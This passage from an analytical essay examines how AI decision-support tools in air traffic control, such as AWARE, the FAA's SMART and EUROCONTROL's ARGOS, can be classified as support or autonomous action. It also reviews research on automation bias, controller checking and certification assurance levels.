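Advice can become wrong while it is on the screen. Even if the second airliner could slow by 40 knots instantly, a 30-second delay would reduce the closest distance from 5.4 miles to 5.2, and a delay of more than about 50 seconds would reduce it to below 5. Advice to climb would remain safe for longer. An expiry time calculated for each option would therefore be more accurate than one fixed time for all.

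AWARE's module treats its advice as valid for 30 seconds, a period designers can change, and then recalculates. If two options have similar scores, a small change in the wind forecast could switch the top suggestion from "climb" to a turn while the controller is already speaking to the crew. The tool could avoid this by keeping the original suggestion on the screen for as long as it remains safe.

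If nobody responds to its advice, a Level 1B tool sends nothing. It should keep the conflict highlighted, remove expired advice and look for new options, which become fewer as the aircraft get closer. For example, in the last minute before the aircraft are closest, AWARE's module stops suggesting altitude changes of 1,000 or 2,000 feet because they might interfere with onboard collision avoidance equipment.

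AWARE also has an "execution mode", which Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe in two ways. In the first, the assistant carries out a manoeuvre by itself after informing the controller for a set period, initially 30 seconds. In the second, it carries out the manoeuvre if the controller accepts. Only the first version allows autonomous action, because the controller's silence is enough to trigger the manoeuvre. The concept of operations for such a tool has to state which version applies.

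Most of the interviewed controllers preferred an assistant that left the decision to them. They wanted automatic execution only when they lacked the time or awareness to resolve a conflict themselves. In those situations, they would also be least able to check a clearance before the system sent it.

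## Testing whether a system only supports or acts autonomously

The controllers who wanted an assistant to leave decisions to them were asking for a Level 1 tool. There is a short argument that such a tool never acts autonomously:

1. Traffic changes when someone issues a clearance or a flow measure, which is a traffic manager's instruction to adjust demand, such as a delayed departure or a different route.
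2. At Level 1, a person chooses the clearance or flow measure and issues it.
3. An act that a person has chosen is not an autonomous action by the system.
4. Therefore, when traffic changes, a Level 1 system has not acted autonomously.

The conclusion follows, but the second step is partly a definition of Level 1. A tool that sends clearances unprompted was never at Level 1, so it doesn't refute the argument. The hard part is showing that the second step is true of a particular product in a working control room.

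The first step also has exceptions. A crew may leave its cleared path in an emergency or to avoid a collision. Traffic can also become dangerous because nobody issues a clearance. If a bad wind estimate causes the tool to miss the conflict at flight level 270, the two airliners pass 2.8 miles apart without any new clearance. The tool has then contributed to a loss of separation without acting, so showing that it never acts autonomously does not prove that it is safe.

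### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can check the second step by putting five questions to the supplier and the control centre, and preferably also to the people who use the tool:

- Who selects the act?
- Who transmits it?
- What happens if the person does nothing?
- Can the person refuse in the time available?
- Who answers for the result?

The controller who presses the button to issue a clearance may not have selected it. To find out whether the controller or the tool makes the selection, the reviewer should check whether controllers can issue a clearance that the tool did not propose, and look in the logs for cases where they did.

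Transmission can be hard to trace when several programs are involved. Suppose a tool writes its preferred route into a flight plan database, and a second program sends every changed route to the crew. The tool's supplier could truthfully claim that its product transmits nothing. The reviewer must therefore follow the message from the tool to the cockpit and note each point where a person must act for it to continue.

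The easiest question to test is what happens when the controller does nothing. In a simulator, the controller takes no action while the tool runs. If an aircraft receives a new clearance that nobody approved, the tool has acted autonomously.

Whether a person can refuse in time depends on the workload as well as the interface. If checking one suggestion properly takes 40 seconds and a controller can spare a quarter of each hour for it, the controller can check 22 suggestions an hour. If the tool produces 60, the controller has only 15 seconds for each, and most will not be checked properly. Even when the average rate is manageable, suggestions can arrive together. If three arrive at once and each expires after a minute, the controller reaches the third after 80 seconds, which is too late to refuse it if the tool acts when it gets no reply.

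Some person or organisation is accountable for the result even when a system is fully autonomous, so asking who is accountable does not help to classify an act as support or autonomous action. The question is still worth asking because the accountable person may have had no way to prevent the result.

### Responsibility under the rules of the air

Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's rules of the air, gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and responsibility for operating it within the rules, whether or not they are at the controls. The EU's Standardised European Rules of the Air (Regulation 923/2012) repeat both provisions. A pilot who finds a clearance unsatisfactory may ask for a different one, and the controller will issue it if practicable.

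On the ground, ICAO's Annex 11 and the European rules place the duty to issue clearances that prevent collisions on the "air traffic control unit", such as a control tower or an en-route centre. Licensed controllers do this work, but the duty as worded belongs to the unit, so a unit could be answerable for a clearance that no person had seen. A supplier's promise that "the service provider remains responsible" does not show that a person selects anything.

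The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, part of the European ATM Master Plan, is looser on this point. Under the roadmap, humans and automation will "share responsibility" for safety and efficiency, which makes sense only if it means sharing the work. The roadmap also calls for human responsibilities to match human capabilities and limitations, which is a good standard for judging whether someone can refuse in time.

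### SMART: who decides

The FAA began limited use of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026, at the three main airports around Washington. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, developed the tool under a 12-year, $875 million contract. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, SMART uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict traffic flows and identify potential conflicts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES*, which announced the contract, describes its purpose as coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart.

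SMART is intended for traffic managers, not controllers. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, relied on this distinction in an interview in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* "The machine never makes a decision," he said, because the traffic manager chooses whether to accept a recommendation.

The FAA's account of the process supports him on the final choice. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* explains that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to individual air traffic facilities, where local management decides whether to implement them.

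But "never makes a decision" is too broad, because SMART picks which flights to propose changing and how, and people may never discuss a flight for which it proposes nothing. Having several people in the chain also protects less than it seems to. If each of the three groups independently caught 80% of bad recommendations, only 0.8% would get through, but 20% would if the second and third groups simply trusted the first.

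People also do the transmitting. This became a public issue on 13 November, when a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours, three days after the FAA extended SMART to the whole country. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause and noted that the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. In Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford traced the failure to a contractor's technician who forced through a router change on a faulty fibre line.

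Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy went further and claimed that SMART "is not even plugged in" (Wilkins, 2026, *'Duffy Lied'*). Earlier that week, the FAA had announced that it would now use SMART in the airspace of all 22 en-route centers. Both statements can be true if Duffy meant that SMART is not connected to the controllers' own systems. Even without that connection, a tool can change traffic if people act on its recommendations.

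It is less clear what happens if nobody responds. The FAA says local leadership "can choose to accept or pass on" the suggestions, which suggests that a recommendation lapses unless someone adopts it, but a reviewer would want to confirm this in the written procedures. If a measure took effect unless the facility objected by a deadline, the local manager would have a much smaller role than the FAA describes. Even then, the action would not necessarily be autonomous, because a person at the command center might have approved the measure.

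A manager should usually have enough time to refuse a proposed reroute. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA uses the platform to plan hours, days and even weeks ahead, so a manager could look into a doubtful reroute, while a controller with five minutes to resolve a conflict could not. Managers have less time when the weather changes quickly.

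It is harder to tell how often people do refuse. By 10 November, the FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days. The figure counts only reroutes, so it doesn't show how many suggestions the specialists or facilities turned down.

Controllers remain responsible for separating the aircraft, so, as with any flow measure, the person who accepts a recommendation is often not the one who deals with its consequences.

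If SMART works as the FAA describes, it would probably be Level 1B under EASA's scheme, which does not apply in the United States. The classification would also have to cover airlines' use of the system. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. A person decides whether to adopt a suggested route in either case, but an airline planner who adopts one makes their own choice, while a traffic manager who adopts it as a flow measure gives the airline an instruction.

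### SMART: what the critics object to

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it until its safety had been established, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. He had also heard that controllers had received no training on the tool and had not been consulted about its design. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries.

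The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, was more restrained. In a statement quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, it said it had not been involved in SMART's "design, testing, or implementation" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce. The statement doesn't endorse the tool or show that it is unsafe, and Nelson rightly points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that it doesn't establish a lack of testing either.

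More than two dozen lawmakers wrote to Duffy and Bedford on 9 October, complaining that they had seen no safety evaluation (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had also heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. Officials gave a different account. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026) summarises it as phased operational testing, employee training and assessments before the national expansion.

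That expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to a second letter, which 24 House Democrats sent on 24 November. They asked what data justified it and how air traffic control would keep working if SMART failed. At the hearing a week later, Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the effort and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no specific benchmarks.

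Most of these objections are compatible with Buckendorf's claim. The critics mainly asked whether SMART's recommendations are good and whether staff know how to use them. A person can approve a bad recommendation, so evidence that controllers remain in charge doesn't resolve their objections. Bedford's reply to Johnson had the same weakness. Separating SMART from the controllers' systems limits the harm a fault could do, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are. His best example of a benefit was also hypothetical. Nineteen flights bound for Reagan National had to divert around a fast-moving storm, and he said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find other routes.

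Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, challenged the claim that SMART has no tactical role and leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. If that were true, he argued, the main aviation unions would be saying so too, but "we are hearing the opposite". His claim goes further than NATCA's September statement. Union testimony on how the recommendations reach controllers would be useful evidence, because controllers know better than the supplier whether they can reject a recommendation.

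### TCAS: advice that pilots must follow

The collision avoidance system TCAS also gives advice, but under very different rules. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be closest to its own aircraft. Its resolution advisories, such as "climb" or "descend", typically come 15 to 35 seconds before that. It is designed for a pilot who starts to respond within five seconds.

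European rules require pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if a controller has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict.

Pilots have so little discretion because the advice to one aircraft depends on what the other does. When both carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both descend at the same rate, they gain no vertical distance. This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend, and its TCAS then told them to climb. They followed the controller, while the crew of a Boeing cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS advisory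 to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died.

The same "climb" advisory leads to an autonomous action in one aircraft and not in another, depending on whether the autopilot or the pilot flies it. If a pilot flying by hand does nothing after the advisory, the aircraft stays on its path, so the manoeuvre is not an autonomous action, even though the pilot has little choice about following the advisory. When an Airbus autopilot flies the advisory, the manoeuvre is autonomous because it goes ahead unless the crew intervenes.

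### ARGOS: clearances from the system itself

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht control centre is developing ARGOS, a system intended to issue clearances itself. If ARGOS selects the descent to flight level 260 and sends it by data link without a controller's approval, the action is autonomous. The crew can still answer UNABLE, but only after the system has issued the clearance.

The controller would be a "supervisor" in the European plan's terms. They would decide which aircraft the automation guides, but before anyone knows which clearances those aircraft will need. If Maastricht used the same software only to suggest clearances, and controllers chose and issued them, it would be decision support. A reviewer therefore has to look at how a system works in each mode, because its name is not enough to classify it.

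| Question | SMART, as the FAA describes it | TCAS, pilot flying | TCAS, autopilot flying | ARGOS, issuing clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Facility management, from recommendations | TCAS | TCAS | ARGOS |
| Who transmits or carries out the act? | FAA staff | Pilot | Autopilot | ARGOS |
| What if the person does nothing? | Apparently, the suggestion lapses | No manoeuvre | The manoeuvre goes ahead | The clearance goes out |
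| Can the person refuse in time? | Usually, with hours or more to decide | Only for safety reasons, within seconds | By disconnecting the autopilot, within seconds | Depends on the warning time and workload |
| Who answers for the result? | The FAA for the flow measure, controllers for separation | Pilot in command | Pilot in command | The air traffic control unit |
| Autonomous action? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

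### Is mandatory advice control in all but name?

One objection to the "No" for TCAS with a pilot flying is that if the pilot has to do whatever the system advises, the system's output determines what happens, and the pilot only relays it slowly to the controls. Replacing the pilot with an autopilot would change the result only when the pilot was late or made a mistake. On this view, it is misleading to call one arrangement "advice" and the other "autonomous action".

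One reply is that the pilot still has some authority, though it is narrow. A crew with a stall warning may have good reason not to climb, and the safety exception lets them refuse. A false advisory also has no effect unless a person follows it. Human regulators wrote the rule that crews must follow TCAS, after weighing what happens when crews choose for themselves, and they can change it. A pilot who obeys the rule is accountable for flying the manoeuvre properly, while regulators are accountable for the rule and manufacturers for the equipment.

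This is enough to show that mandatory advice is different from autonomous action, but not that the pilot decides. When an advisory is correct and the aircraft can follow it safely, TCAS has made the decision, and the rules forbid the pilot to make another. With a pilot flying, TCAS does not act autonomously, but this does not mean that a person made the decision.

Level 1 requires both, so a tool whose users must accept its output is not at Level 1, even if a person speaks every clearance. TCAS has no AI level under EASA's 2024 paper because it contains no machine learning, but a machine-learning system used under the same rules could not qualify as Level 1B.

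In a 2015 white paper, Airbus, the European pilots' association ECA, the controllers' organisation ATCEUC and the international controllers' federation IFATCA insisted that human decisions must always take primacy over a system, whatever the level of automation, especially during recovery from abnormal or degraded operations. They also supported some automation, recommending more advanced conflict detection and less routine work such as frequency changes. But "always" is too strong if it covers TCAS, where the rules put the machine's advisory above the controller's instruction because human primacy had proved dangerous. The principle is more convincing for en-route control several minutes before a conflict, when a controller has time to think and may have information that the tool lacks.

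Many tools will fall between free choice and legal obligation. Suppose a control centre lets its managers reject a recommendation but requires a written justification each time, and counts rejections in their performance reviews. The software is the same and managers can still formally refuse, but refusing now takes extra work and may hurt their reviews, so the reviewer needs to look at staff rules as well as the interface. SMART is a possible case. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the lawmakers' November letter mentioned reports of possible FAA retaliation against staff who had warned that the quick rollout of SMART could be unsafe. The FAA declined to comment. The reports concern objections to the rollout, not to individual recommendations, but if the reports are true, staff who saw colleagues punished might also hesitate to reject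 a recommendation.

A person who is free to refuse a system's recommendations may still accept almost all of them out of habit or trust, and examining the rules or the interface would not reveal this.

Where refusal really is impossible, the rules on responsibility should reflect that, as those for TCAS already do. When a crew leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, European rules relieve the controller of responsibility for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The responsibility returns once the crew is back on its clearance, or is returning to it and has accepted a new one, and the controller has acknowledged this. A control centre that required its controllers to accept a tool's clearances, but still held them responsible for separation as if they had chosen freely, would give them less protection than the TCAS rules do.

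## When people follow the advice without checking it

Only evidence about controllers' behaviour can show whether the person at Level 1 really decides, because the rules and the interface don't show how carefully controllers check a tool's suggestions.

Automation bias takes two forms. A controller may act on a wrong suggestion, such as a descent into the traffic at flight level 260, or may overlook a conflict because the tool didn't highlight it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, treats the two separately, as incorrect advice and missing advice. Researchers often call only the first "automation bias" and the second "complacency". A tool that ranks manoeuvres can lead to both errors, while one that only highlights conflicts mainly leads to the second.

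### Better routine work, worse recovery

Much of the debate is about a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published in 2014. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher if the machine takes over a later function, such as choosing an action instead of analysing data, or does more within the same function.

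Every experiment compared at least two degrees. Because the results came in many different units, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of +1 means that every step up in automation went with a higher result, and −1 means the reverse. They then averaged the values across experiments:

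| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. More automation went with better routine performance but poorer recovery from failures. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Workload was also lower with more automation, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

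The correlations measure how consistent an effect is, not its size. A difference of one second and a difference of one minute produce the same ranking if both are statistically significant. So a control centre can't use the −0.34 to estimate how many more conflicts its staff would miss.

The researchers also looked separately at six experiments that compared help with analyzing information against help with selecting an action. The correlations in these experiments were much stronger, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They think this is because people who choose an action themselves remember the situation better and can take over more easily when the automation stops.

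On EASA's scale, that boundary falls roughly between Levels 1A and 1B, so a supplier who moves from highlighting conflicts to recommending manoeuvres may change the controller's job considerably while the tool stays at Level 1. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team behind the meta-analysis. The evidence is a good reason to test for the effect when adding recommendations to a tool, but it is too limited to settle where the boundary is.

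### Licensed crews in a plant simulator

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had already criticised the levels framework, doubted that such results carry over to professional work. In their response to Kaber, they argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, which makes it hard to predict performance in complex systems from experiments on simple ones.

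Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The automation was a computerised system that helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and they worked with a manual version and three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the predicted effect, and the expected effects on workload and on performance in a failure did not appear.

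Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a different kind of failure, in which a valve failed to close but the support system kept working. The equivalent in air traffic would be a crew ignoring a clearance while the conflict detector worked perfectly. A good detector should help the controller in that situation, but the test would not show what the controller does when the detector itself misses a conflict.

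They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. A controller may know that altitude matters without knowing that a particular aircraft is at flight level 260. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern.

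The objection about the valve is convincing, and it is enough by itself to show that the study does not refute the lumberjack effect. But the reply adds no new evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis had very little, and that it is still an open question whether the effect holds in real work settings. For air traffic, experiments with traffic are more useful than further argument about the plant.

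### Missed conflicts in simulated traffic

The most direct evidence comes from *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), in which experienced, fully qualified controllers used an aid for detecting conflicts in a simulation of "Free Flight", a concept in which pilots share decisions about separation. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

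That result concerns one conflict, but it shows that professional experience doesn't remove the problem. The 2014 meta-analysis includes this work and records no correlation with routine performance or recovery, so someone who read only the averages would not learn about the missed conflict.

More recent experiments are larger but use people with much less training. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses, and left participants to resolve the conflicts. Another resolved conflicts automatically. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once. Because there was only one failure, the miss rate is simply the share of participants who missed it:

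| Aids provided | What failed | Miss rate compared with automatic resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | (baseline) |
| Both | Automatic resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

The aid that only highlighted aircraft, which is close to a Level 1A tool, had by far the worst result when it failed. This goes against the expectation that people stay more alert when the machine does less. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. They still made every decision about the aircraft they looked at, but many did not look at the pair that the tool had failed to highlight.

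A second experiment from the same university had a different result. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) assigned 102 students to a highlighting aid and 102 to automatic resolution. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total, six of which the automation missed. The two groups caught about the same share of the missed conflicts, but the highlighting group was 12.1 seconds faster, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.

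The number of failures may explain much of the contrast. Students who see the tool miss a conflict every 15 minutes or so have good reason to keep searching for themselves, while Bowden's participants had no such warning before their single failure. A control centre would be unlikely to accept a detector that misses one conflict in five, so the single failure is closer to what a controller would face. But Griffiths and colleagues gave their students only about an hour of training before the scenarios, and the sector typically held eight aircraft at a time. Licensed controllers have scanning habits that students lack, so 42 points is a poor estimate of how often they would miss a conflict.

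### What a drop in checking costs

The same tool, at the same AI level, can lead to more or fewer errors depending on how often the controller checks its recommendations. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. If the controller catches 90% of the wrong ones and replaces them with good decisions, 2 errors remain. If the controller catches 50%, 10 remain.

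| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the controller catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |

A supplier who halves the number of wrong recommendations could make the results worse if controllers respond by checking less. If a tool gives 20 wrong recommendations and controllers catch 90% of them, 2 errors remain. If the improved tool gives 10 and controllers catch only 50%, 5 errors remain. With controllers catching 50%, the supplier would have to reduce the wrong recommendations from 20 to 4 to bring the errors back down to 2.

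A crew or another controller may notice a remaining error before it leads to a loss of separation. The difference between the two controllers would be hard to see in the records, because both accept nearly every recommendation. The one who catches 90% of the errors accepts 982 of the 1,000 recommendations, and the one who catches 50% accepts 990.

### Why people stop checking

Checking advice takes time that busy people need for other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Controllers can't easily ignore a crew waiting for an answer on the radio, but nothing prompts them to check a pair of aircraft that the tool hasn't highlighted.

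Griffiths and colleagues asked participants every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Among those with highlighting, each extra point of workload above a participant's own average roughly halved the odds of catching a conflict that the tool had missed, and added almost 6 seconds to the response. For someone who normally catches 80% of such conflicts, one extra point would reduce that to about 67%, and a second would reduce it to 50%. Fatigue above a participant's own average also lowered the odds, by a factor of 1.71.

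When participants with highlighting trusted the tool more than usual, they were more likely to catch its misses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have been a sign that people had learned to predict the tool's errors. However, in an earlier experiment by the same team, participants responded more slowly as their trust in automatic resolution rose. Because these results are inconsistent, it is unclear whether telling controllers to trust a tool less would improve checking.

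Rare errors also make checking seem pointless. If 20 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a controller has a 13% chance of receiving 100 correct ones in a row, but the chance rises to 82% if 2 in 1,000 are wrong. After weeks of correct advice, a 30-second check that has never found an error starts to seem like wasted effort.

Following the tool can be reasonable on average. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and a hurried controller would be wrong 3% of the time, accepting every suggestion leads to fewer errors than ignoring the tool. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that such deference still interferes with people's ability to act as autonomous agents and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. This is a good objection to an arrangement that only works because nobody checks. It has less force against a controller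 who accepts a suggestion after a quick look so they can handle two more urgent conflicts, because deciding where to direct attention also takes judgement.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. A controller who relies on highlighting gets less practice at searching for conflicts, and one who relies on ranked manoeuvres gets less practice at working out solutions. Either could eventually struggle to tell whether the tool is wrong. In simulated air traffic control, people who detected conflicts better by hand intervened faster and more accurately when automation failed, although much of the variation between people had other causes.

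This shows that skill helps in a failure. It doesn't show that automation erodes skill, because an experiment that lasts a few hours can't show a skill fading over years. Fading skill also can't explain the 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues found, because their students had no long-established skill to lose. A more likely cause is poorer awareness of the traffic, which could affect a controller on the first day with a new tool.

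*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the influences on whether people check a system's advice under users, technical design and organisations. A user's experience and self-confidence matter, but an employer can also contribute to the problem by judging controllers on how many aircraft they handle and allowing no time for checking.

### Good advice that people reject

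People can also rely on a tool too little. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice. Reducing one can easily increase the other, since a person who becomes more suspicious of all advice will reject more of the correct advice.

The invented example can also include the errors controllers make when they reject a recommendation and decide alone. Suppose a controller working without the tool makes a bad decision 3% of the time, or 30 times in 1,000. One controller rejects 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 5% of the 980 correct ones, which is 49. That leaves 67 decisions to make alone, about 2 of them bad. Adding the 2 wrong recommendations the controller accepted gives a total of about 4 errors. A much more sceptical controller rejects all 20 wrong recommendations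 but also half of the correct ones, and so makes 510 decisions alone and gets about 15 wrong. That is worse than the 10 or so errors of the colleague who catches only half of the tool's mistakes.

MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) describes a series of simple experiments in which people under-used automation. A researcher named Riley asked students to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on a target. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used it under normal conditions, and 50% did when the workload was high. Some of this reluctance was sensible, because a system that is right half the time is no better than guessing.

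More surprisingly, the share of students using the automation did not drop after it failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. People may therefore ignore an aid that works and also keep using one that doesn't, so a control centre can't assume that staff who have seen how a tool performs will adjust how much they rely on it correctly.

False alerts are a common reason for controllers to stop paying attention to a conflict detector. The detector in the earlier example produced about eight alerts, six of them false, so a controller using it could soon learn that most alerts are false. If the controller then dismissed half of all alerts at a glance, a detector that finds 98% of true conflicts would bring only 49% of them to the controller's attention. The controller might find some of the others by scanning the screen, but not if they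 have stopped scanning because the tool is supposed to do it.

### Remedies

One way to prevent blind acceptance is to have controllers decide before they see the advice. The tool could hide its ranking until the controller has picked a manoeuvre, and then flag only disagreements. Controllers would get practice and could not copy the tool's answer. However, this loses most of the time the tool was meant to save, and with a tool that detects conflicts, the controller would have to search the whole screen before seeing its results.

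Controllers could decide before seeing the recommendation in only a sample of cases, but a small sample would prevent few errors. If they did this for one recommendation in ten, the sample would include about 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations. Even if they caught 95% of those and, as before, 50% of the rest, the number they missed would fall only from 10 to about 9. Sampling would still keep controllers in practice at deciding for themselves.

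Jovchevski and colleagues discuss "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their reasons, and "defeaters", which give users reasons to doubt a conclusion. Both add what the paper calls epistemic friction, a deliberate obstacle to accepting a claim too easily. For the two airliners, a defeater might read, "This descent assumes that the traffic at FL260 will climb on time." This is more specific than a warning to be careful, and a controller can check it. But the case for these tools is mainly ethical, and a control centre would still need to measure how much they slow controllers down and whether controllers start to click through them without reading them.

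Displaying the tool's confidence could help controllers focus their checking on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 20 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, that it marks 100 as doubtful, and that controllers catch 90% of the errors among those but only 30% among the rest. If 15 of the 20 errors are among the 100, controllers catch 15 in total and 5 remain, half as many as if they caught 50% of all errors. If the confidence display is no better than chance, only about 2 of the errors are among the 100, and almost 13 remain. A display this poor is worse than none, because controllers check the unmarked recommendations less carefully and most of the errors are there.

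Giving people more information about how a tool works has less predictable effects, and in MAHALO it did not reliably change how controllers responded. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which uses a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, lists four features that influence how much people depend on an aid: its transparency, its reliability, the difficulty of the problem and the degree of automation. It also notes that most earlier research on these influences used aids that diagnose a situation, not aids that recommend an action. The evidence is therefore a better guide to Level 1A tools than to Level 1B tools.

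Practising failures in a simulator helps with the problem of rare errors, because a controller can see more wrong advice in an afternoon than in a year of work. The two 2025 experiments give indirect evidence that this might help. The highlighting group showed a large weakness after a single failure, but not in the experiment where participants saw repeated failures. The 2014 meta-analysis may overstate the difficulties of staff who have had such training, because none of its 18 experiments trained people on a first failure.

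*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A training session would need to include both missing and wrong advice, at times the controllers can't predict and with enough other traffic to keep them busy. It should also include plenty of correct advice, or controllers may learn to reject all advice.

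In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, adding highlighting to automatic resolution helped participants detect failures of automatic resolution only when the highlighting still worked. In that case, participants with both aids detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those with automatic resolution alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both aids failed, the miss rate was 15 points higher. If we take these differences at face value, adding highlighting reduces misses overall only if it also fails in less than about 35% of the cases where automatic resolution fails.

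The same reasoning could apply to a Level 1 tool that both highlights conflicts and recommends manoeuvres. If both functions use the same trajectory prediction, one wrong wind estimate can prevent both the highlight and the recommendation from appearing. A highlight based on a separate, simpler prediction would usually be less accurate, but it would be more likely to appear when the main model is wrong.

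## Getting a Level 1 system approved and keeping it at Level 1

An AI level describes how a person and a system divide the work, not how much harm a failure could do, which engineers call criticality. Suppose an airport's AI program predicts when each flight will reach its gate and updates the passenger displays without anyone's approval. Each update is an autonomous action, but a wrong one only sends some passengers to the gate too early. A Level 1A radar display takes no action, but if it shows an aircraft at flight level 280 when the aircraft is really at 260, a controller could send another aircraft down into its path.

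### Assurance levels

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says the AI level is "rather independent" of criticality and that a Level 1A application could be safety-critical. The applicant works out what could happen if each part of the system failed, then gives that part an assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developer has to build and test it. Software assurance levels (SWAL) for air traffic systems run from SWAL 1, the most demanding, to SWAL 4. Aircraft systems have a similar scale that starts at A.

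EASA accepts in its September 2026 conference paper that an AI tool approved organisations use in their own work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A supplier might make a similar argument for a less demanding level because the controller checks every output, but a controller who has 15 seconds for each suggestion does not verify it fully and independently.

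EASA has little experience with learned components in service, and it does not yet have accepted ways to show that they meet its hardest objectives. The 2024 paper therefore limits what the agency will accept at first:

| How the model learns | Air traffic software | Aircraft items |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: from examples with known answers | SWAL 3 or 4 | Level C or D |
| Unsupervised: from examples without answers | SWAL 4 | Level D |

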